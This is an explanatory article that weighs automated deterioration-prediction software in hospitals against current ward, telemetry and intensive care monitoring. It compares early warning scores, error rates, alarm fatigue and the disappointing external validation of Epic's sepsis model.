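# Should AI-driven patient monitoring in hospitals be automated? Its errors weighed against current practice

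## How are hospital patients monitored today, and what would it mean to automate it?

Patient monitoring means repeatedly or continuously checking a patient's vital signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood carries, which a finger clip can estimate), blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Hospitals do this mainly to catch deterioration while there is still time to treat the cause. Deterioration is a worsening that may lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Many hospitals also have a rapid response team of critical care staff, who come when a ward patient may be deteriorating.

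Hospitals have begun to use software for parts of patient monitoring. Some programs only display a risk score, while others call the rapid response team before anyone has checked the alert. Whether automation is wise depends equally on how often the software errs and how often current practice does. Monitoring now varies a great deal from one part of a hospital to another.

### Ward, telemetry unit, intensive care

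On a general ward, a nurse takes each patient's vital signs about every four to eight hours (Khanna, Hoppe and Saugel, 2019, *Automated continuous noninvasive ward monitoring*). This is called intermittent monitoring, or "spot checks". Between rounds, usually nobody measures anything. *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023) gives the usual load as four or five patients per nurse. At the Israeli hospital in *Where internal medical patients receive intensive interventions*, each nurse had nine to twelve. Some ward patients there had a bedside monitor with an audible alarm, but the monitor was not linked to a central station, so somebody had to be near enough to hear it.

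Telemetry is continuous monitoring of the heart's rhythm from a distance. Electrodes on the chest send an electrocardiogram to a screen elsewhere, where a technician watches the traces of many patients. Hospitals introduced it in cardiac intensive care in the 1960s and later extended it to ordinary wards, according to *Utilization of Continuous Cardiac Monitoring on Hospitalist-led Teaching Teams*, which estimates that it takes about 20 minutes of nursing time per patient per day. The Cleveland Clinic moved its technicians off site. They notify the ward of trouble and may contact the emergency team directly if they think a cardiac arrest is coming. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that about 42% of their notifications came from problems such as failed leads and interrupted signals. Even if the patient is well, a loose electrode interrupts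 monitoring until a nurse reattaches it.

In intensive care, one nurse looks after one or two patients, and monitors record vital signs continuously. An alarm sounds when a value crosses a limit, which staff can change. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, summarises interviews with six German intensive care nurses who said they regularly adjusted the limits to the patient. They also said it was dangerous when colleagues grow tired of the noise and turn every alarm off. This is known as alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action.

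The number of audible alarms depends heavily on the settings. McGrath and colleagues describe finger sensors on general wards that sound only when oxygen saturation stays below a limit of 80 to 85% for 15 seconds. Intensive care units typically use a higher limit. At one hospital, the ward settings produced 4.2 audible alarms per 24 hours of monitoring, compared with 83 under the intensive care settings. Some clinicians objected that a patient in distress might go unnoticed for longer. The reply was that without the sensor, the same patient would have had no alarm at all between rounds.

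Most of the argument about automation concerns the general ward because it has the least monitoring of the three settings, yet nearly half of all adverse events in hospital patients happen there, according to figures cited by Khanna and colleagues.

### Five steps

Patient monitoring has five steps in any setting. A person or machine *measures* the vital signs, *detects* when they are worrying, and *notifies* someone who can act. That person *assesses* the patient and, if necessary, *treats* them. The patient safety literature often uses fewer steps. McGrath and colleagues, for example, list failures to recognise, relay and react. Five steps are more useful here because a machine can take over measuring without detecting, or detecting without measuring.

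A ward nurse measures, detects and notifies, and often makes the first assessment too. In telemetry, a device measures, technicians and the monitor's alarms both detect problems, and the technicians notify staff. In intensive care, a machine already measures, detects and notifies, and no one approves an alarm before it sounds. Few people would call a bedside alarm artificial intelligence, but it automates more of these steps than much of the software that hospitals now buy under that name.

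### From points to probabilities

Detection has changed more than any other step. A single reading is a poor guide on a ward, so hospitals combine several into an early warning score, a number that summarises the patient's risk of deterioration. The standard British score is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets out the current version. Each of six vital signs gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from a healthy range, and being on supplemental oxygen adds 2 more.

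For example, a woman who had bowel surgery two days ago breathes 22 times a minute (2 points). Her oxygen saturation is 94% (1) on ordinary air (0). Her systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading, is 105 (1), her pulse is 104 (1) and her temperature is 38.4°C (1). She is awake and not confused (0). These points add up to a score of 6.

None of those readings would be alarming alone, which is the argument for adding them up. The Royal College of Physicians objects to systems that react only to single extreme values, pointing out that a patient can reach 12 points without having one.

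The total then determines what staff should do. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a patient who scores 0 needs checking at least every 12 hours, and one who scores 1 to 4 at least every four to six hours. At 5 the nurse must request an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, which is where the rapid response team comes in. (A single reading worth 3 points also calls for hourly checks and a review by the ward's doctors.)

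So the woman with 6 points should get an urgent review, but not yet the emergency team. If the nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 96%, she loses the point for low saturation but gains two for the oxygen. Her score is now 7, which meets the emergency threshold. The higher score makes sense because a patient who needs oxygen to reach a normal reading is sicker than the reading suggests, but it also shows that a single point can determine whether the emergency team is called.

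A nurse can work out NEWS on paper. An electronic record can also calculate the score and raise the alert automatically, so a hospital can automate detection without a trained model. The college welcomes this, provided that nobody alters the points or thresholds, but insists that the score is "not a barrier or alternative to skilled clinical judgement". It says staff who think the score is too low or too high should take the case to a more senior colleague.

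A trained model differs first in what goes into it. NEWS leaves out age and chronic illness on purpose. The model that Escobar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, developed at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, combines vital signs with laboratory results, chronic conditions, instructions about resuscitation and the time the patient has already spent in hospital. Nor did a committee choose the weights. The developers fitted them to 649,418 past hospital stays, 19,153 of which included a deterioration. The method, logistic regression, is much older than the current wave of AI. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

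risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

An automated system also differs in its output, which is an hourly estimate of the patient's chance of deteriorating within 12 hours rather than points with a prescribed response. The hospital has to decide what chance is worth an alert. Kaiser Permanente chose 8%, which gives about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. If the estimate is right, a patient at that threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in that time. The designers accepted this from the start, and anyone who wants a warning before the danger is obvious has to accept it too.

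A model from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation also predicts deterioration over 12 hours, using new data every 20 minutes. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary model from the company whose electronic records many American hospitals use, scores each patient from 0 to 100.

### Four ways to connect the software to the staff

A score does nothing until it reaches somebody, and hospitals have made that connection in quite different ways.

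The mildest form of automation is to show the score in the record and do nothing more. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that adds a coloured icon to the list of patients that nurses and doctors already use. Its developers set it so that 2 to 3% of patients would be red and 20 to 25% yellow. NEWS scores the pulse itself, whereas CONCERN uses how often nurses record vital signs and comment on them, which medicines they withhold and what they write in their notes, on the theory that a worried nurse checks more often. The detection is automatic but relies on nurses' vigilance, so a hospital that took the icon as a reason to check patients less would presumably weaken the signal behind it.

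At Kaiser Permanente, specially trained nurses at a remote site review the patient's record after each alert before they contact the hospital's rapid response nurse. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the software texts the rapid response team without this review when a patient's Epic index reaches 60. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending doctor to avoid delay and extra paperwork.

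In closed-loop control, the most automated form of monitoring, a system measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions software that changes a patient's oxygen flow with little human input. A working example is FreeO2, a Canadian device that raises or lowers the flow according to the reading from a finger sensor.

| Arrangement | Measure | Detect | Notify | Assess | Treat |
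|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown in the record (CONCERN) | Staff | Software | No active alert; staff see the icon | Staff | Staff |
| Alert screened by a remote nurse (Kaiser Permanente) | Staff | Software | Remote nurse | Remote nurse, then bedside staff | Staff |
| Alert sent straight to the team (RWJBarnabas) | Staff | Software | Software | Rapid response team | Staff |
| Closed-loop control (FreeO2) | Device | Device | Not needed for routine changes | Device, for oxygen only | Device, for oxygen only |

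Hospitals that use the same software can belong in different rows because they handle its alerts differently. St. Luke's, a health network based in Pennsylvania, uses the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas, but St. Luke's sends scores above 60 to a nurse at a remote hub, and only some alerts go directly to the patient's care team or the rapid response unit. At another hospital, studied in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, an alert from the index started a joint procedure for ward nurses and physicians. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*, a St. Luke's nurse said she had noticed a patient's raised heart rate and was about to open the chart when a critical care doctor rushed in because an automatic alert had already gone out.

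This is why "should monitoring be automated?" has no useful yes-or-no answer. A hospital can automate one step and leave the next to people, and the steps on either side then limit what the automation can do. *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the index there recalculates every 15 minutes from information already in the record. On a ward where a nurse takes vital signs every four to eight hours, most of those recalculations must use the same pulse and blood pressure as the one before. New blood results or nursing notes may change the score, but a sudden fall in blood pressure will not until somebody measures it. The finger sensors that McGrath and colleagues describe measure all the time but apply a very simple rule to the readings. Somebody could reasonably favour automatic measurement for every patient, want a nurse to screen the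 alerts, and oppose automatic treatment outright.

### What counts as an error

Software that detects deterioration can be wrong in two ways, and the usual measures of its accuracy are all calculated from one small table. In an invented example, a system scores 1,000 ward patients, of whom 30 later deteriorate.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in time to act | 15 true alerts | 45 false alarms |
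| No alert in time | 15 misses | 925 patients correctly left unflagged |

A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have, and is not about to have, the event it warns of. A miss is an event for which no alert came early enough to act on, so an event flagged only two minutes before a cardiac arrest may well count as a miss. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, here 15 of 30, or 50%. (The Kaiser Permanente model's sensitivity at its chosen threshold is 49%.) Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the system does not flag, here 925 of 970, or about 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that the event follows, here 15 of 60, or 25%. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 95% specificity for a system in which three out of four alerts are false.

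Non-actionable alarms, which call for no change in care, are a common complaint that the table does not capture. They may be true or false. If the software correctly flags a patient whose doctors are already at the bedside giving the right treatment, the table counts the alert as a success even though it interrupts staff.

The table also depends on what counts as "deteriorates", which developers define differently. Escobar and colleagues count an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. Rossetti and colleagues also include cardiac arrest, sepsis and a call to the rapid response team, so the two projects' sensitivities are not comparable. Counting calls to the team is especially awkward for a system like the one at RWJBarnabas, because an alert that summons the team would cause the event it is supposed to predict and so be counted as correct. If only transfers and deaths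 count, an alert that brings the team early enough to prevent both is recorded as a false alarm.

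## How much does present-day monitoring miss, and how many false alarms does it raise?

Doctors and nurses who work without prediction software also miss problems and raise false alarms. Their misses are hard to count on a general ward, because the patient's record contains only what somebody measured. A few research teams have therefore put continuous monitors on ward patients, hidden the readings from staff, and compared them with the readings staff took on their usual rounds. In intensive care, machines measure patients continuously, so the main complaint there is about alarms.

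### What happens between rounds

In *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent* (2015), Sun, Sessler and colleagues used this method to study low blood oxygen after non-cardiac surgery at the Cleveland Clinic and a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario. A finger sensor recorded oxygen saturation every minute for up to 48 hours. Of the 833 patients aged 45 or over with enough data to analyse, 37% had a spell of at least an hour below 90%, and 11% had one of at least six hours. For comparison, a patient starts to collect NEWS points below 96%.

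The researchers had nursing records for 594 of the Cleveland patients. Nurses measured saturation five or six times a day and recorded a value below 90% in only 30 patients. Of the 237 patients who had spent at least an hour below 90%, 214 had no low value in their nursing record. This is the source of the often repeated claim that routine checks miss 90% of prolonged episodes, but the figure counts patients rather than episodes.

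One patient's oxygen saturation was below 90% for 2,026 minutes, an average of 36 minutes in every hour, yet the lowest of the nurses' 12 readings was 92%. Unlucky timing can hardly explain this, because 12 readings at random moments would have had only about a 1 in 60,000 chance (0.4¹²) of missing every low value. Sun and colleagues suspect that the check itself raises the reading, because the nurse wakes the patient, who then breathes better for a while. They also cite reports of nurses encouraging a patient to breathe deeply until the reading looks normal, then recording that reading. They discuss an earlier comparison by Taenzer and colleagues, who found that saturations charted by hand averaged 6.5% higher than electronic ones and mainly blamed inaccurate recording. If any of these explanations is right, extra rounds would help less than one might expect, and a sensor left on a sleeping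 patient would help more.

Low oxygen may be less common on an ordinary ward than these numbers suggest. The analysis included only 833 of the 1,500 patients enrolled. The equipment weighed about 33 kilograms, and the patients who unplugged themselves from it were probably the healthier ones. The researchers also smoothed the readings over several hours, so "an hour below 90%" means that the trend was low for an hour, though some individual readings may have been higher. Nobody measured saturation before surgery, so some patients may have been close to their normal level. Covidien, which makes the oximeter, paid for the study.

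Results from other patients vary. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reported that patients in the trial's routine-care arm spent a median of 103.5 minutes with oxygen saturation below 90% in the first 48 hours. But in *Hypoxemia in trauma patients receiving two different oxygen strategies*, only three of 60 injured patients spent at least five minutes below 90%, and none of the three was on a ward at the time.

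Routine checks do better with low blood pressure. Turan, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence, Severity, and Detection of Blood Pressure Perturbations after Abdominal Surgery*, recorded mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, every minute for about two days in 312 patients. In 18% of them it stayed below 65 mm Hg for at least 15 minutes, and routine checks missed 47% of those patients (margin of error 34 to 61%). Pressure was above 130 mm Hg for at least half an hour in 7% of patients, and routine checks missed 96% of these episodes.

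In 34 patients, however, a routine check found a pressure below 65 and the continuous monitor did not. Eighteen per cent of 312 is about 56 patients, so the checks missed about 26. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since the 34 presumably needed only a single low reading and the 26 needed 15 minutes of them. But they are close enough to raise doubt that the continuous monitor was always right.

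Breteler, Leigard and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring*, tested a different wearable device against the standard monitors of four European hospitals. It measured heart rate very accurately, but its blood pressure readings averaged 8.9 mm Hg higher than those from a catheter in the artery, with errors typically ranging from 23 too low to 41 too high. A patient whose true pressure was 65 might have shown anything from 42 to 106. Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) report in *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* that ordinary automatic cuffs substantially overestimate low pressures. This error would hide some of the episodes a nurse is looking for.

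### How many of the missed episodes mattered?

A patient can have an hour of low oxygen that nobody notices and still go home well. Sun and colleagues did not examine whether the low readings were linked to complications, and they acknowledge that low oxygen may largely be a sign of underlying disease rather than something worth treating in itself.

The evidence on blood pressure has the same weakness. The panel of specialists led by Saugel found that patients with low pressure after surgery have more kidney injury, heart trouble, readmissions and deaths, and that the risk rises with the time spent at low pressure. But the panel could not tell whether low pressure causes the harm or sicker patients simply have both. When doctors avoided clonidine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, patients had less severe low pressure but no less organ injury. Daniel Sessler, who worked on both studies with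 hidden monitors, sat on this panel, so its caution does not come from hostility to continuous monitoring.

Even if low blood pressure is only a sign of illness and does no harm itself, noticing it may lead staff to the bleeding or infection behind it. The case for better detection depends on the abnormality appearing early enough and having a treatable cause.

The number of low-oxygen episodes that count as missed depends heavily on the threshold. *Mortality 30, 60, and 90 Days After Discharge Is Greater in Patients* mentions a dispute over how well a cut-off of about 90 or 92% tracks harm. Sun and colleagues write that all clinicians believe a saturation below 85% warrants treatment. Of the 594 patients, 54 (about one in eleven) had spent at least an hour below 85% with no low value in their nursing record, while more than one in three had an unrecorded hour below 90%. The lower figure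 seems to me the fairer one for judging routine care, because it counts patients whom a doctor would have wanted to treat.

Saugel and colleagues report that clear abnormalities precede about 60% of critical events such as death and unplanned admission to intensive care. The other 40% would come without a clear warning however often staff measured vital signs. When there is a warning of cardiac or respiratory arrest, vital signs usually worsen 6 to 12 hours beforehand. Nurses who do rounds every four to eight hours will normally take at least one set of readings in that time, so someone must have seen abnormal values in some of the patients who went on to arrest.

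### After somebody notices

*Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 2,010 deaths of hospital patients in the United Kingdom between 2010 and 2012, in which the most common reason for harm was a failure to recognise deterioration or act on it. A continuous monitor may help a nurse recognise that a patient is getting worse, but it does much less when the nurse has already called a doctor and is still waiting.

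Sometimes staff take readings but do not turn them into a usable score. Breteler and colleagues note that early warning scores are often incomplete or missing. The woman in the earlier example had a NEWS of 6, including two points for her breathing rate. If the nurse had not counted her breaths, the total would have been 4, and she might have had another routine check four to six hours later instead of an urgent assessment. Software that adds up the points would make the same mistake unless it treated the missing value as a problem.

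*Postoperative Respiratory Impairment Is a Real Risk for Our Patients* summarises an analysis of closed malpractice claims over breathing emergencies after surgery. Patients had no respiratory monitoring in 53% of the cases and inadequate nursing assessments in 31%. In 42%, the emergency came within two hours of a nursing assessment, so a ward that doubled its usual number of rounds could still have missed many of them. These percentages describe severe cases that ended in a legal claim and can't be generalised to all surgical patients.

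### How well doctors predict deterioration

The comparison so far has been with nurses' measurements. Doctors and nurses also judge which patients are likely to get worse, and a prediction model has to improve on that judgment to be of much use.

Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, tested the predictions of interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, against the Rothman Index, a commercial early warning score that uses vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. The study took place on the general medical wards of an American teaching hospital in 2015. At the end of the day shift, interns gave the percentage chance that each of their patients would need the rapid response team or an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 24 hours. They made predictions for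 1,874 patient-days, and the patient deteriorated on 35 of them (1.9%).

Researchers usually summarize such a test with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The interns scored 0.70 and the Rothman Index 0.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. Earlier studies of doctors on general wards, which Arnold and colleagues cite, found values from 0.69 to 0.84.

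The counts behind an AUROC are more useful to a hospital than the AUROC itself, which doesn't show how many patients the hospital would miss. The last row of this table is calculated from the other rows.

| Who rated the patient high risk | Patient-days flagged | Deteriorated within 24 hours | Share of the 35 deteriorations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | 37% |
| Rothman Index | 235 | 14 (6.0%) | 40% |
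| Both | 61 | 7 (11.5%) | 20% |
| Either | 396 | 20 (5.1%) | 57% |

The interns missed 22 of the 35 deteriorations, and about 94% of their high-risk ratings were false alarms. The software's results were almost the same. When only 1.9% of patients deteriorate in a day, even someone who picks out patients at three times the average risk, as the interns did, will be wrong most of the time. It would be unfair to criticize software for a 94% false alarm rate without mentioning that doctors who knew the patients did no better. But an automatic false alarm may bring a whole team to the bedside, while an intern's may lead only to a second look at the patient.

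The interns and the software agreed on only 61 of the 396 patient-days that either flagged. Counting a flag from either would have caught 20 deteriorations instead of 13 or 14, but with many more flags. A statistical model that combined the two had an AUROC of 0.75 in the paper's abstract and 0.78 in its results. Either figure suggests that the interns and the software each catch something the other misses.

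The study was small, however, and with 35 events it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.12. The researchers, rather than the interns, determined that 12% of the interns' patients would count as high risk, because they sorted the interns' percentages into groups of about the same size as the software's to make the two comparable. The interns could also have looked up the Rothman Index on a separate screen of the record, so their judgement may not have been entirely unaided. They were harder to reach for an interview when their patients were sick, which may have removed some of the cases that a doctor at the bedside would have found easiest.

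### Alarms in intensive care

Continuous monitoring sets off many alarms. McGrath and colleagues give a rate of 83 alarms per patient per day for a finger sensor with intensive care alarm settings. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear about 83 alarms in a 12-hour shift, not counting those for blood pressure or heart rhythm.

The share of alarms that matter is less certain. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) reports that 74 to 99% of monitor alarms are non-actionable, citing Cvach (2012) and Drew and colleagues (2014). This range is old and covers different kinds of monitors and settings. The paper's abstract also presents it as the false-positive rate in British remote patient monitoring, even though that is a different claim about a different group. Two of the paper's three authors work for the company behind a system for suppressing such alerts.

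At the low end of that range, 74% of the nurse's 83 alarms need no action and about 22 do, so it makes sense for her to look up every time. At the high end, 99% need no action, which leaves an average of fewer than one alarm per shift that does, and none in many shifts. It would then be fairly reasonable for her to learn from experience to respond more slowly, though she would also be slower to respond to the rare alarm that matters.

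Research on wards and research on alarms partly cover the same events, because an accurate alarm can still be non-actionable. In the study by Sun and colleagues, 21% of patients averaged at least 10 minutes per hour with oxygen saturation below 90%. An alarm set at 90% would have sounded repeatedly for many of those patients, and the readings would have been accurate. Researchers studying ward care would count those episodes as missed, while those studying alarms might count many of them as a nuisance. Before complaining about both, a hospital needs to decide which low readings it wants staff to act on.

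Evidence that frequent alarms slow staff down also needs careful interpretation. Misro and colleagues write that clinicians respond more slowly to genuine events when most alerts need no action, and that in some settings they override more than 90% of alerts. The work they cite for this concerns decision-support alerts in computer systems, which a doctor can dismiss with a click. A bedside alarm may go on sounding, so the figure does not directly apply to bedside alarms. In the 2026 trial, Khanna and colleagues suggest alarm fatigue as one reason continuous monitoring did not lead to more treatment, but the records of nurses' actions were too poor to check this.

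### Fewer alarms without AI

Hospitals can remove many alarms without a trained model, by changing the limit that triggers the alarm or adding a short delay before it sounds. A delay works because many alarms come from a brief dip or a moving finger and end by themselves. McGrath and colleagues describe ward settings that use both a changed limit and a delay, and these produced 95% fewer alarms than the intensive care settings.

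A delay of a few seconds does little harm, since a patient who is really deteriorating will still be beyond the limit when it ends. Lowering the limit is a harder choice, because with the limit at 80%, a patient could stay at 82% all night without setting off an alarm. Sun and colleagues found that 3% of patients spent at least half an hour below 80%, and a sensor set to that limit would have caught them. But among patients with no low reading in the nursing record, 10% had spent an hour or more below 85%, and only the higher limit would have caught some of them.

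Staff can also set alarm limits for individual patients. Someone with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen saturation that would be alarming in anybody else. Misro and colleagues' system therefore accepts 86% or above in a patient with a documented history of such disease, but investigates any reading below 94% in a patient without one. The system includes "agents" but makes these decisions with fixed rules. In a simulation, it correctly suppressed 82 of 98 alerts. But all 98 were invented examples of false alarms, so a system that silenced everything would have scored 100%. A useful test would include patients who were really deteriorating and count how many of their alarms the rules suppressed.

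Better nursing routines may reduce the number of abnormal readings. *Construction and application of an evidence-based prevention and management protocol* describes a programme for elderly patients with hip fractures that requires at least three days of monitoring after surgery. Before the programme, 13% of patients had an oxygen saturation below 90% on the first day after surgery and 19% on the second. The rates were significantly lower once the programme was in place. No patient in either group had a documented cardiac arrest or died during the study, so it is unclear whether the programme prevented serious harm.

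These measures affect what counts as a fair test of automation. Software will look impressive on a ward where nurses leave breathing rates blank, or in a unit that has never adjusted its alarm limits. A hospital that has already taken these simple measures is a tougher test, because the software has fewer errors left to remove.

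## How accurate are the automated systems, and where do their errors come from?

Most alerts for a rare event are false, even when the software is good. Suppose a system scores 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom (2%) are going to deteriorate, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the other 980 patients, which is 98 people, so only 16 of its 114 alerts (14%) are right. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate, the general formula is:

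positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients who deteriorate | True alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 80% | 95% | 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100% | 90% | 2% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because it would find only four more patients. Halving the false alarms among the other 980 would raise it much more. For half the alerts on this ward to be correct, specificity would have to reach about 98.4%.

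The first and last rows are for the same software, but the patients in the last row were sicker, and the alerts there were right more than three times as often. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the positive predictive value that a vendor measured elsewhere, even if the software works equally well in both places.

### Six scores on the same wards

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of differing definitions of deterioration by comparing six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health System hospitals. For all six, deterioration meant a move from the ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours. Three of the scores were commercial models (the Epic Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index and eCART, sold by AgileMD), and three were simple points scores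 (the original NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS).

To compare the scores fairly, the researchers took a NEWS of 5, the threshold for an urgent assessment, and chose the threshold on each other score with the closest sensitivity. The last column of this table can be calculated from the one before it.

| Score and threshold | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that are right | False alarms per true alert |
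|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 0.895 | 52% | 97.2% | 17.3% | 4.8 |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 | 52% | 94.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| NEWS2, 6 | 0.831 | 50% | 94.2% | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| MEWS, 3 | 0.757 | 44% | 94.6% | 8.2% | 11.2 |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 0.828 | 51% | 92.3% | 6.9% | 13.5 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 | 51% | 91.5% | 6.3% | 14.9 |

The percentages of correct alerts are low partly because the researchers tested each score at one random moment per stay. Patients deteriorated in 4.6% of stays, but judging from the table's figures, only about 1.1% of patients were within 24 hours of deteriorating at the moment tested.

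eCART raised half as many false alarms as NEWS for each real case. But the much simpler NEWS did better than the Epic index and, at this threshold, better than the Rothman Index. So whether a score counts as AI tells a hospital little about its accuracy. Edelson and colleagues credit eCART's lead to its method and its inputs. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It also takes in trends, such as the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores include.

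At the thresholds in the table, every score gave a median warning of at least 20 hours. At higher thresholds that matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7, the median was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS, an hour or less for the Epic index (at a threshold of 54) and zero for the Rothman Index. Counting whole stays, the Epic index caught 54% of deteriorations at a threshold of 54 and 30% at a threshold of 65. RWJBarnabas and St. Luke's act on an Epic score of 60, which would have missed between 46% and 70% of deteriorations at Yale.

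The ranking of NEWS above the Epic index is plausible but not settled. In two of three earlier studies at other universities, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. One of these, at Vanderbilt, counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, which Edelson and colleagues think may have favoured the index. Edelson also owns a stake in AgileMD, and she and Churpek receive royalties from the eCART patent.

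They also calculated eCART afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had run live. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for the same version of eCART. In one health system, its AUROC was 0.817 when run live and 0.825 when recalculated later for the same stays. That difference is about a tenth of eCART's lead over the Epic index at Yale, so it can't explain the lead.

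When eCART ran live on 205,946 new admissions at 21 hospitals, its AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. eCART's AUROC was lower here than the 0.895 at Yale at least partly because Churpek and colleagues counted every score, while the Yale study counted one per stay. Churpek's group also counted every score in a larger set of past admissions, where 9.0% of eCART's alerts were correct at a threshold of 93. That is about ten false alarms for each true alert, twice as many as at Yale, with the same software and nearly the same threshold.

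### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of disappointing accuracy is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression that Epic developed using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

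*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and reported an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figures. The model's sensitivity was 33%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two Houston emergency departments, cites these results as a reason for testing the model elsewhere.

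Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses and reduce false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false positives, but it would also have added misses to a system that already missed two cases in three. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

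Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets its formal definition, and a prediction made after treatment starts is of little use to them. A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), looked at 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the definition. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

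| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5% of the patients the model flagged went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage did not help identify who was at higher risk. One likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs partly reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

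Leakage probably accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the AUROC of a simple model that the researchers built without using orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction is harder for any model because less is on record early in a stay. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patient outcomes. An effect on outcomes would not change these accuracy figures.

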